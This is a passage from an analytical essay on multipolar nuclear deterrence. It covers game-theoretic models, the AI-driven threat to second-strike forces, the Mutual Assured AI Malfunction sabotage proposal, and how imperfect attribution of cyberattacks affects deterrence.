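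He calls deterrence between Russia and China purely hypothetical. But he also quotes Arbatov's warning that Chinese missiles could reach the main cities and nuclear bases of European Russia, which is a reason to doubt that claim. Luchina thinks the Kremlin may grow more cautious as China's forces expand, but not enough to end the partnership.

China's government says it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires, and in November 2025 it repeated its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades it relied on what the scholar Wu Riqiang calls first-strike uncertainty, in which an attacker cannot be sure of destroying every Chinese missile. This approach is cheap, but it makes retaliation uncertain, and better American sensors and missile defenses increase that uncertainty. Luchina interprets China's nuclear build-up as an attempt to remove this weakness and to make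 the United States accept that each country can destroy the other.

If he is right, China needs more weapons that can survive an attack, but it doesn't need to match any other state's arsenal. The Pentagon's evidence partly fits this reading. Kristensen and Korda report its assessment that China is preparing to launch on warning, before incoming missiles arrive. This would keep China's missiles from being destroyed in their silos but leave little time to detect a false alarm.

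### One defender and two challengers

Warhead counts leave out how the two rivals behave toward each other. *Double deterrence* (Zagare, 2023), an essay written to support US Strategic Command, examines this behavior using Perfect Deterrence Theory, which Zagare developed with Marc Kilgour. He objects that classical deterrence theory treats a state as rational when it decides whether to attack, yet expects it to retaliate even when retaliation no longer serves its interests. Perfect Deterrence Theory assumes that states are rational at every step, so a threat is credible only if the state making it would rather carry it out than give in.

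If two challengers pursue separate disputes independently, existing theory is enough. A defender that can deter the harder one can also deter the easier one, as long as the two disputes are unlikely to erupt at the same time. If the challengers act as one, the defender faces a larger opponent, as in the Cold War. New theory is needed only when one challenger waits to see whether the other moves first. The waiting challenger's choice then depends on how the defender handled the first challenge, and the first challenger may be counting on the waiting one's help.

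Zagare's game runs as follows:

1. The first challenger makes a demand or leaves things as they are.
2. The defender gives in or resists.
3. If the defender resists, the first challenger backs down or presses on. If it presses on, the second challenger joins the conflict or stays out.
4. If the defender gives in, the second challenger may make its own demand, which the defender can again accept or resist.

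Varying the players' preferences produces 36 versions of the game. When all three players know one another's preferences, the status quo survives in 26 versions. It fails in the other ten, and in all of those the defender would rather give in than fight. In six of the ten, the first challenger will press on with or without help. In the other four, it will press on only with help and expects to get it. The second challenger's preferences therefore matter in few cases, and Zagare advises the defender to concentrate on deterring the first. The 36 versions are not equally likely, so the counts are not probabilities. When the players are uncertain of one another's preferences, Zagare finds that the second challenger matters most if the defender's and first challenger's threats are both only moderately credible. He expects this around the time a rising challenger catches up with the defender in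 power.

The advice relies on an assumption, which Zagare points out, that any defender willing to resist would rather fight both challengers than give in to the first. But a defender might be willing to fight China alone over Taiwan and still give in rather than fight China and Russia together. If this defender expects Russia to stay out, it will resist, so China makes no demand because it prefers the status quo to war. If the defender expects Russia to join, it will give in, so China makes its demand and gets its way without Russia having to act.

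The war in Ukraine is one piece of evidence about such behavior, with the roles reversed. *Tripolar Instability* (Litwak, 2023) notes that China gave Russia diplomatic support and bought its oil, but withheld arms sales and warned Putin against nuclear escalation. China also did not use the war to attack Taiwan. But American troops were not fighting in Ukraine, so China may have been less tempted than it would be during a war between Russia and the United States.

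### The three-person duel

A well-known puzzle suggests that having two stronger enemies can help the weakest state. Three gunfighters take turns shooting, from the worst shot to the best, until one is left. The worst hits one time in three, the middle one hits two times in three, and the best never misses.

The worst gunfighter should fire into the air. If he kills the middle gunfighter, the best one will certainly kill him next. If he kills the best, the middle one shoots at him. If he misses on purpose, the other two fire at each other, because each is the greatest danger to the other, and he gets the first shot at the survivor. He then has a 40% chance of surviving, compared with 38% for the middle gunfighter and 22% for the best. Aiming at the best would cut his chance to 31%.

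The order of fire affects each shooter's chance of surviving. If the best shot goes first, he kills the second-best and then has a two-in-three chance of surviving, while the worst has a one-in-three chance.

The puzzle applies only to states that can destroy one another's ability to retaliate. If a man who is hit always lives long enough to shoot back, killing the best marksman is suicidal. States can also hold their fire indefinitely. If all three do, they all survive, which is better for each than any odds in the duel. A weak state with a secure second strike therefore does not need its enemies to destroy each other.

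Real arsenals fall between these extremes, where a third state can either discourage or encourage a first strike. Krepinevich concedes that an attacker that uses weapons on one rival exposes itself to the other, which should discourage it from striking first. But a state that waits and is hit is also exposed to the third state, and he thinks this danger will matter more in a crisis.

Schelling's rule allows a rough comparison of the ways a third state could change the decision to strike. In the first version of the wait-or-strike game, a state lost 4 if it struck by mistake and 6 if it waited by mistake, so the threshold for striking was a 40% chance of being attacked. If the third state adds 4 to the loss from striking by mistake, because striking uses up weapons, the threshold rises to 57%. If it adds only 1 to that loss but 4 to the loss from waiting by mistake, the threshold falls to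 33%.

Missiles with several warheads support Krepinevich's conclusion, because they leave an attacker with more warheads in reserve. The Russian-Chinese partnership also supports it, because China would have little to fear from Russia after attacking the United States, while a weakened United States would have to worry about both.

### Rivalries in a chain

Most nuclear states face only some of the others, in chains where one state's protection against a second alarms a third. China builds weapons with the United States in mind, India with China in mind, and Pakistan with India in mind. SIPRI reports that India still plans for war with Pakistan but is increasingly developing missiles that can reach all of China. India recently fielded the Agni-V, which can carry several warheads. Pakistan has to consider that India could use the same technology against Pakistani bases, and it is developing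 a multiple-warhead missile too.

If China grew from 620 warheads to 1,000, and India kept its present ratio to China and Pakistan its present ratio to India, India would go from 190 warheads to about 306 and Pakistan from 170 to about 274. Pakistan's arsenal would grow even though China is its partner and neither China nor the United States had meant to threaten it. These figures are only illustrative, because India has so far put much of its effort into the range of its missiles, and a state that wants a retaliatory force does not need to preserve a ratio.

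A treaty between two states can also break down when one of them responds to a third. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations. Luchina thinks the real motive was probably to match China's land-based missiles, which the treaty did not cover. Washington later announced that it would station such missiles in Germany, and in August 2025 Russia ended its own moratorium on deploying them. On his account, a measure against China created a new threat to Russia.

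Krepinevich suggests that low treaty limits may encourage India or Pakistan to seek great-power status, and that the three largest powers could discourage them by building up to perhaps 6,000 deployed warheads each. That is almost ten times China's present stockpile. India would then have much more to fear from China, which could give it its strongest reason to expand its own arsenal.

AFSTRAT's *Asymmetric Core* claims that regional nuclear states make simultaneous global stability mathematically impossible. It uses the "core" from cooperative game theory, the set of arrangements that no group of players could improve on by breaking away. If the core is empty, then whatever the agreement, some group could gain by leaving it. That is a reason to expect shifting alignments, but it doesn't imply that anyone gains by starting a nuclear war.

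### Two crises at once

Extended deterrence, the promise to defend allies, is the deterrent promise most vulnerable to the arrival of a second rival. The United States has promised to protect allies in both Europe and Asia. It can threaten Russia and China with the same warheads as long as only one of them challenges it, but it may not have enough if both do so at once.

It is reasonable to hope that two crises won't happen at once if crises are independent. If Asia and Europe each have a 10% chance of a serious crisis in a given year, the chance that both have one that year is only 1%. But if a crisis in Asia leads Russia to start one in Europe half the time, the chance of both rises to 5%.

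Astorino-Courtois (2021), in *Strategy and Planning for Diterrence and Triterrence*, uses a Chinese attack on Taiwan to show how deterrence changes with Russia's involvement. If Russia has no stake, the United States has to deter only China. If Russia is watching for an opportunity, the United States must also deter Russia from joining. If a separate crisis over Ukraine is already under way, the United States must deter both and keep them from coordinating. She warns against planning as if every dispute involved all three states, because treating a bystander as an enemy may turn it into one. Lowther and Cimbala would probably reply that a force large enough for only one crisis encourages a second.

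Litwak adds that the Cold War superpowers fought mainly over regions where neither had vital interests. But China regards Taiwan as a vital interest, and Russia regards Ukraine as one, so each may accept more risk than the United States will.

Two simultaneous crises would leave the United States short of conventional forces first, and extra warheads are a poor remedy for that shortage. An aircraft carrier or a battery of interceptors can't be in the Baltic and the Taiwan Strait at the same time. An ally that gets no conventional help has to rely more on the American nuclear threat, just when the United States has the strongest reason to reserve its nuclear weapons for the other enemy.

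Some allies want more protection. In July 2025 Britain and France declared they could coordinate their nuclear forces, and in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in French warheads. A second guarantor helps Europe if the United States is busy in Asia. It also gives Moscow more warheads to count on the Western side, which makes the bargain Nelson and O'Hanlon describe harder to reach.

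### Non-nuclear forces in the calculation

Conventional weapons affect these calculations mainly by changing the share of nuclear forces that would survive an attack. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda believe have nuclear missions. Both governments took care to keep the conflict conventional, but Pakistan learned that even a conventional war could damage its nuclear forces.

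AI could make such attacks cheaper by helping drones and missiles find launchers and aircraft on the ground. If the surviving share falls from 26% to 20%, the table of surviving shares shows that the arsenal needed against two rivals rises from about 3,100 to 4,000 warheads, even if neither rival adds any. AI-assisted air defenses around the same bases could raise the share again. A mid-sized holder without nuclear weapons can therefore affect a nuclear balance by lending an ally its drones and sensors or by protecting the ally's bases.

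Missile defense works later, by reducing how many surviving weapons get through. Luchina lists American interceptors or radars in South Korea, Japan and Guam among the systems that could weaken Chinese retaliation. South Korea faces a threat from North Korean missiles, but China has to judge the equipment by what it can do, whatever its owners intend.

China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all have missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. A state under attack may not know which kind of warhead an incoming missile carries, and a third state within range may not know whether it is a target.

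Kristensen and Korda write that AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems. They assume it mostly helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring, and does not yet advise on targets or launches, though secrecy makes this hard to confirm.

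## Whether an AI lead could end mutual deterrence

If AI lowers the share of a state's nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, the state can compensate for a while by building more. If that share fell almost to zero, no affordable arsenal would be large enough to deter an attack, and a single state could come to dominate the many others that hold AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns of this outcome and calls it a "strategic monopoly". The paper distinguishes it from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could overwhelm its rivals with cyberweapons or drones but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons.

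The distinction does little to reassure the United Arab Emirates or South Korea, which have no nuclear weapons and would have to rely on an ally's, but it is vital for a nuclear state. In their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that the American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and nearly 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to make either country do what it wants. They attribute this largely to the two countries' nuclear weapons. A state that grew rich and strong through AI would face the same obstacle unless AI also helped it disarm its nuclear-armed rivals.

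### What an attacker would have to do

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things an attacker must do at the same time. It must keep the victim from launching on warning, find and destroy the victim's submarines, find and destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks cost has protected nuclear forces more than physical limits have. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build.

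Part of this danger predates today's AI. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that they repeated the warning 17 years later. Pimpale uses their 2017 work on missile accuracy. Cold War missiles often missed by so much that they needed huge warheads to destroy a silo, and the fallout would have killed millions. A missile that lands within a few meters of its target could use a very small warhead, and Pimpale estimates that such a strike would kill tens of thousands.

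This argument is convincing for silos because they don't move. But accuracy does not help an attacker find a submarine or a truck-mounted missile, and the lower death toll depends on no weapons surviving to be used in retaliation.

### Finding submarines and trucks

Mobile launchers are probably the hardest part of the Russian and Chinese arsenals to destroy, according to Winter-Levy and Lalwani. AI could combine images from satellites and stealth drones with intercepted radio signals to follow launchers that human analysts would lose. But a launcher can keep moving after the last sighting. If it drives at 30 km/h for the 20 minutes a missile takes to arrive, it could be anywhere within 10 km, an area of about 314 square kilometers. At 60 km/h, the area is four times as large. Roads and terrain would narrow the search, but the attacker would still need to track every launcher at once, almost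 continuously.

The defender also has cheap countermeasures. Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest netting over roads, decoys, faster trucks, fewer radio transmissions, and jamming or destroying the attacker's satellites. The defender could also use AI to feed false information into channels that foreign intelligence services monitor.

Pimpale relies on two kinds of satellite to find submarines. In some conditions, radar satellites can pick up the faint wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellite lasers might detect even a stationary submarine at depths of up to 200 meters in clear weather. He accepts that both methods give only occasional sightings and that underwater drones would have to track submarines continuously. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that the sea will ever become fully transparent, because a slow submarine at depth is very quiet, the ocean is noisy, and false alarms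 are common. Submarines can also stay in defended waters close to home. An essay for West Point's Modern War Institute adds that the defender could send out underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine.

Edward Geist thinks AI may help the side hiding its forces more than the side searching for them. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, summarizes Geist's view that AI could work as a "fog of war machine", which would leave an attacker unable to trust its own picture of the enemy. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase for something that threatens stability. Deception protects deterrence when it misleads an attacker about where the launchers are, but it could set off a war if it misleads a state about whether an attack has begun.

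### Silencing commanders and intercepting missiles

An attacker might also stop the order to fire from reaching any missiles it left intact. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a warning system outright, but AI that finds software flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could help an attacker delay or confuse it. The defender already has little time to respond, since a submarine's missile on a low trajectory can travel 2,000 km in about ten minutes.

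States usually defend against this by deciding in advance what happens if orders stop. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a semi-automated Soviet system that passes launch authority down the chain if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Such plans make cutting off a commander much less useful, but they also make a broken communications link more dangerous.

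Missile defense would have to stop whatever was left. This part of Pimpale's case depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to neutralize it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, which puts the defense at a disadvantage. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the advantage would shift to the defense.

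That is a hundredfold cut, however. Pimpale predicts a tenfold cut, which would only make the two prices equal. Even that is ambitious on his own evidence. He uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research takes 28–48% of spending and administration another 21–22%. If AI made both free, production would still cost 31–51% of the original total, so the saving would be twofold or threefold. For a tenfold cut, production would also have to become roughly 70–80% cheaper. Pimpale gives a reason to expect some of that, since a star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But he also says his forecast requires no progress in robotics, and without it the labor of assembling tens of thousands of interceptors may not get much cheaper.

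He wants to put them in orbit, which raises the cost. Satellites keep moving, so only a fraction would be near the enemy's launch sites at any moment, but the attacker must pay for all of them. The defender's missiles may also get cheaper if its AI is only a little behind the attacker's.

### The odds of destroying everything

If an attacker has the same chance of destroying each weapon, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is that chance raised to the power of the number of weapons.

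| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 20 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | practically zero |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 61% |

An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each weapon will almost certainly suffer retaliation from a force of 100. Small countermeasures also have large effects. If decoys and jamming reduce the chance per weapon from 95% to 80%, an attack on 20 weapons that might have succeeded will almost certainly fail.

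Missile defense has the opposite effect. If the strike destroys 95% of the weapons and interceptors stop 90% of the rest, each weapon has only a 0.5% chance of getting through, which is the last row of the table. This figure assumes one warhead per weapon. If a single submarine survives with 40 warheads, the same interceptors have about a 1.5% chance of stopping all 40.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this calculation. One software flaw could make the attacker lose track of every submarine at once, and one breakthrough in sensors could reveal them all. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the tracking works, in which case the attacker destroys each weapon with a probability of 99.5%. There is a 10% chance that the defender has fooled it, in which case the probability is 54.5% and about 45 weapons survive. The average is still 95%, but the chance of destroying all 100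 weapons is now about 55% instead of 0.6%, because most of the failures occur together, when the tracking is fooled.

Shared failures therefore make a first strike more likely to destroy every weapon, but they also make a failed strike far worse for the attacker. They reduce the protection a defender gets from having more weapons. A hundred submarines with the same weakness are little better than ten, so a defender gains more from adding a different kind of weapon than from adding another of the same kind.

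An attacker would also have to trust its own estimate of success. To be 95% confident of a success rate of at least 99%, it would need about 300 trials in a row without a failure. It could run those trials as exercises against its own submarines, but they can't reproduce an enemy's secret countermeasures, so the first realistic test would be the war itself. Any leader who would lose a city if the estimate was slightly wrong has a strong reason to hold back. This risk is the best argument that deterrence will survive, though it would do less to restrain a leader who expects to be attacked anyway.

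### Why smaller arsenals are exposed first

A "weapon" in the table means a separate target. Britain relies on submarines alone and normally has only one on patrol. Boats in port are easy to hit. If an attacker can track and sink the one at sea with 95% probability, it also has a 95% chance of disarming Britain, however many warheads the boat carries. Adding a second submarine at sea would lower that chance only to 90%, while adding 20 mobile launchers instead would lower it to 34%. Pimpale notes that Russia and China have mobile launchers but Britain and France do not. France does have nuclear-armed aircraft in addition to its submarines.

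North Korea has launchers but little room to hide them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani count the size of China, Russia and the oceans among the main obstacles to a disarming strike, and small countries lack this protection. The attacker also doesn't have to be a superpower. South Korea already plans conventional strikes on the North's nuclear forces, and the Modern War Institute essay raises the question of how better AI tracking by South Korea would affect a crisis on the peninsula.

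A state that could be disarmed won't necessarily be attacked. If Russia struck Britain, for example, it would have to expect an American response. But if Britain could no longer count on its own submarine, it would depend more on Washington, as any small nuclear power in that position would depend more on a larger protector. So if AI erodes nuclear forces gradually, the independent deterrents of mid-sized states will probably weaken first. The nuclear order would become more bipolar before any state came close to a monopoly.

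The fear of such a strike can do harm long before anyone can carry it out. Pimpale expects worried governments to build more weapons, rely more on launching on warning, and aim at each other's satellites and chip factories. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, also warns that the mere possibility of dominance could set off an intense security dilemma and arms race. In Schelling's game, a larger gain from surprise was enough to lower the level of suspicion at which peaceful states attack, and the players only have to believe that the gain exists.

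### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to stop the contest earlier, while the AI is still in training. They are concerned with superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state might reach it by letting AI do AI research. If 10,000 copies of an AI that was good at this research sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of work would take a year. A rival four months behind would then be behind by more than three years of work at the old pace.

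No major power would accept this, they argue, whether the leader kept control of its AI or lost it. Rivals would sabotage the project first, and because every state knows this, none would dare to make an open bid for dominance. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and describe five levels of action:

1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and offices.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
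3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

They think the later steps will rarely be necessary. Burying a data center would not protect it well, because it would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and an insider or a hacker could still get in. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states agree on what each step means, build data centers far from cities, and let inspectors check which projects are dangerous.

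A state with a secure nuclear second strike can wait, but under MAIM a saboteur has to act before the rival's AI is ready and may lose everything by waiting. By the usual standard of crisis stability, this pressure to act early is destabilizing. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the tension comes from building superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace.

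The historical evidence is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries built nuclear weapons, which suggests that governments consider preventive war more often than they start one.

### When to strike, and at whom

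Sabotage works best before training ends. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterward. The trained parameters of the top open models fit in about one terabyte, so nobody could prove that every copy was gone. Bombing the data centers would still limit how many copies the leader could run, but the delay would become easier to make up over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

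The saboteur must therefore act early, when it has the least evidence. Even after American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, some officials in Washington refused to believe that the Soviets had tested a bomb. The Modern War Institute essay argues that superintelligence would probably leave no comparable trace. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China could probably notice rapid American progress in time, but that spies can follow a project more easily than they can predict what the technology will do.

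Lonergan considers it much harder to deter the development of AI than a particular use of it. A threat has to specify what the other side must not do, and nobody can yet say which training run should be prohibited. Development is gradual, and an army still has to adopt a model after it is finished. The threat may also be too weak to stop anybody if everyone believes that superintelligence brings enormous power. And the target may be a private company whose interests differ from its government's. She does accept that threats against chips, power supplies and data centers could have some influence.

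Sarah Kreps's paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues instead that developing artificial general intelligence faster could strengthen strategic stability by shortening the uncertain period. But a faster race would also leave governments less time to agree on which projects are a threat.

### Several guards for one threshold

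Under MAIM, a project is at risk if *any* rival finds it unacceptable. With two powers, only one rival government has to judge the project correctly, but with several, each judges it in light of its own intelligence and fears. If each rival has a 5% chance per year of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one such mistake rises with the number of rivals.

Having more rivals on guard may not stop more real bids for dominance, because each can leave the job to another, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union did in the 1930s. Suppose each rival gains 10 if a real bid is stopped, and the state that carries out the sabotage loses 3. A lone rival acts, because it gains 7 on balance. If there are several, each compares a certain 7 with the chance of getting the full 10 without acting. In the symmetric equilibrium of this game, known as the volunteer's dilemma,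 each rival acts just often enough that any one of them faces a 30% chance that none of the others will act.

| Rivals watching | At least one false alarm in a year | Chance that each rival acts on a real threat | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 70% | 9% |
| 5 | 23% | 26% | 22% |
| 8 | 34% | 16% | 25% |

With these invented figures, adding guards increases both wrongful attacks and missed threats. States prefer to wait for others to act, but a false alarm can still lead to sabotage if a government thinks it alone has seen the danger and so expects no one else to act. In reality, the rivals differ. China has the most to lose from American dominance and the best means to resist it, so it might act as if it were alone, with smaller states contributing intelligence.

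Mid-sized states could do some damage, as Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centers showed. But hitting a facility across the Gulf is far easier than reaching a training cluster in Texas, and a state that attacks an American project risks American retaliation.

### The middle powers' bad options

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) assumes that AI automates the main bottlenecks of AI research and that no international agreement prevents dangerous development. Under these assumptions, the superpowers race, and the race ends in one of three ways: one of them dominates the world, a state that is behind attacks while it still can, or humanity loses control of the AI.

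Middle powers can neither win nor stop this race. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold parts of the chip supply chain, but the study predicts that superpowers would replace those parts within a handful of years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the study describes any such red line as "both hazy and terminal", because nobody can identify the forbidden step and the only response is catastrophic.

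By Zagare's test, a threat is credible if the state would rather carry it out than give in. If France attacked an American data center with nuclear weapons, it would face destruction, while giving in would leave it under a dominant power that might or might not treat it well. Almost any government would give in, so the threat would have little credibility. France could more credibly threaten to run *some* risk of war, as Schelling advised Kennedy to do over Berlin, but that works only if both sides know what the dispute is about.

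The remaining option is what *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the "Vassal's Wager", backing one superpower and hoping for the best. The study points out that the patron would have to win the AI race, keep control of its AI, avoid a major war and then respect the sovereignty of an ally that would have no recourse. If each of these four things had a 70% chance of happening, the wager would succeed about 24% of the time. One co-author, who posts on the forum LessWrong as eva b, therefore wants middle powers to jointly deter the development of superintelligence. A coalition could share the burden and address the volunteer's dilemma by agreeing in advance on who acts, but it would still have to define the threshold for acting.

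The study's conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that access to AI overwhelmingly determines the outcome. If hidden submarines and trucks remain hard to find, a nuclear-armed middle power keeps its protection however far behind it is in AI. Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers to preserve their second-strike capability and not to try to build frontier models themselves. That advice seems sound for a country that already has nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that either AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact and the winner of the race does not rule the world, or it breaks deterrence and puts all countries in danger, whoever wins.

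### How a leader could reassure the others

The leading state has reason to calm these fears, because frightened rivals may attack it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other nations that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This is difficult because a promise that binds a country today may mean little once it is vastly stronger, and because its leaders or their aims may change.

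Making a sacrifice isn't a good way for a state with an AI lead to show good intentions. Suppose a restrained leader gains 10 from avoiding a preventive war, and an aggressive one gains the same 10 plus 50 from dominating its rivals afterward. The aggressive leader would make any sacrifice the restrained one would, so rivals can't use it to tell them apart. A refundable deposit works better because the leader loses it only if it breaks its word, but in this example the deposit has to be worth more than 50.

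Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the deposit. The United States could place many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked someone, the host could destroy them. There would be more possible hosts in a world with several capable states, though a host that depends on the United States for its defense would be a poor choice. The United States might also try to seize the chips as it attacked.

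Congress could also pass a law giving itself a say before any first strike, but the law would need careful wording. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as an operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. That definition could exclude a disarming strike, which might take only hours and involve no soldiers.

The most ambitious proposals would make domination technically impossible. Developers could train AI to refuse any request that violates another country's sovereignty, or engineers could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest acknowledge that users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and that rivals would also need proof that there was no secret second system without the restrictions.

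Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that a small security processor on each AI chip provide part of the proof by confirming what the chip had been used for. If two blocs distrusted each other, each could design its own processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave conflicting results. States outside both blocs could trust the result as long as they believed that the blocs were not colluding. The proposal therefore suits a world with two leading blocs and many other states. However, it covers only chips that have the processors, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden stocks of ordinary chips.

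Partial reassurance may be enough to keep a rival from going to war. A rival fears for its survival only if it believes that AI can deliver such dominance, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would then use it against them. If the rival gives each a 50% chance, it sees a 12.5% danger. If American restraint lowers the third probability to 20%, the danger falls to 5%. A government that would go to war over a 10% risk would then hold back, even without trusting the United States. If there are several rivals, the United States has to bring the danger each one sees below the level at which that rival would go to war, so it must do enough to reassure the most fearful.

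## Deterrence when the attacker is uncertain

A promise not to attack and a threat to retaliate are both worth little if nobody can tell who carried out an attack. Missiles rarely raise this problem. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) quotes William Lynn, a former US deputy secretary of defense, as saying that a missile "comes with a return address" but a computer virus generally does not.

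### More suspects, weaker evidence

Suppose investigators find a trace, such as a piece of code, that appears with probability 0.8 if state A attacked and 0.2 if anyone else did. If n suspects were equally likely before the trace was found, the chance that A is guilty is now 0.8/[0.8 + 0.2(n - 1)].

| Suspects | Chance that A is guilty | How many times likelier the trace must be under A's guilt to make A 80% likely |
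|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4 |
| 5 | 50% | 16 |
| 8 | 36% | 28 |

The trace is equally good in every row, but the number of states that could have left it grows. Deterrence can therefore fail suddenly. A victim that retaliates only when it is 75% sure will act on the trace if there are two suspects but not if there are three, because A is then only 67% likely to be guilty. A's risk of punishment falls from 80% to zero. A victim that accepts weaker proof can still deter A, but with five suspects half of its retaliation would hit an innocent state.

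AI adds suspects because it makes cyberattacks cheap enough for almost anyone to afford. If many states and criminals use the same few open-weight models, investigators will probably also find it harder to identify attackers from their tools.

### A model with many possible attackers

Baliga and colleagues built a game with n possible attackers and one defender. With some probability, one attacker gets a chance to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which represents all its evidence about whether an attack happened and who carried it out, and chooses whom to punish, if anyone. The signal can indicate an attack when there was none (a false alarm), miss a real one (a detection failure), or point to the wrong attacker (a misidentification).

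Attacker i gains x_i from attacking and loses 1 if the defender punishes it. Punishing a guilty state is worth y_i to the defender, and punishing an innocent one is worth y_i - 1, which is negative. Each side knows its own gains but not the other's. Both then follow simple rules:

Attack if x_i > Σ [π_i(s) - π_0(s)] r_i(s), summed over all signals s
Retaliate against i after signal s if β_i(s) > 1 - y_i

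Here π_i(s) is the chance of signal s if i attacks, π_0(s) is the chance of s if nobody attacks, and r_i(s) is the chance that the defender punishes i after seeing s. β_i(s) is the chance that i is guilty given s. A defender with y_i = 0.25 needs to be 75% sure that i is guilty before punishing it. The attacker considers only how much attacking raises its risk of punishment, so a state that expects to be blamed anyway has less reason to hold back.

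The main result is that one aggressive attacker makes the others more aggressive too. Suppose a defender has two equally likely suspects, A and B, and retaliates only if it is at least 75% certain who attacked. At first, a trace pointing to A makes A 80% likely to be guilty, which is enough for the defender to retaliate. If B starts attacking twice as often, the same trace makes A only 67% likely to be guilty, so A can attack without fear of punishment. If A then doubles its own attacks, the figure returns to 80% and A again faces punishment, but both states now attack twice as often as before.

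This game has only one equilibrium, because suspicion depends on how often each state attacks relative to the others. In a second equilibrium with more attacks, the state whose attacks had risen by the largest proportion would look guiltier after every signal and face more retaliation. It would then want to attack less, so this can't be an equilibrium. Models of crime waves, by contrast, often have several equilibria, some with little crime and some with a lot, because the police can be overwhelmed.

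If a victim blamed every intrusion on Russia or China, a mid-sized state with a milder reputation could attack without being blamed. Baliga and colleagues therefore criticize the 2018 US cyber strategy for concentrating on those two powers. They argue that this focus encourages other states to attack, and that the extra attacks make Russia and China less suspect.

### When better detection backfires

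Pentagon strategy has assumed that better attribution means better deterrence. In the model, this depends on which kind of error the defender reduces.

| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Fewer |
| More attacks caught, with identification as good as before | Fewer |
| Attacks overlooked that would otherwise confuse the search for a culprit | Fewer |
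| More attacks caught whose authors are hard to identify | Can be more |
| Extra certainty about evidence already strong enough for retaliation | Can be more |

In one of the paper's invented examples, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. At first, Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. One type of evidence makes Israel 76% likely to be guilty, and another can only come from a Saudi attack. Iran needs 75% certainty to punish a country, so it punishes Israel after the first type and Saudi Arabia after the second. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones produce the second type of evidence. That evidence now makes Saudi Arabia only 38% likely to be guilty, so Iran stops punishing it. Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity, so the first type of evidence now makes Israel only 62% likely to be guilty.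 Iran stops punishing Israel too, and both countries attack whenever they can.

In another example, the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, so finding it after an attack proves North Korea's guilt. But when the snippet is missing, analysts suspect a false alarm, and the United States retaliates less often after ordinary evidence. North Korea's rate of attack rises from one opportunity in four to one in three. These perverse effects require the attackers to know that the defender's evidence has changed, so an improvement that stays secret can only help the defender.

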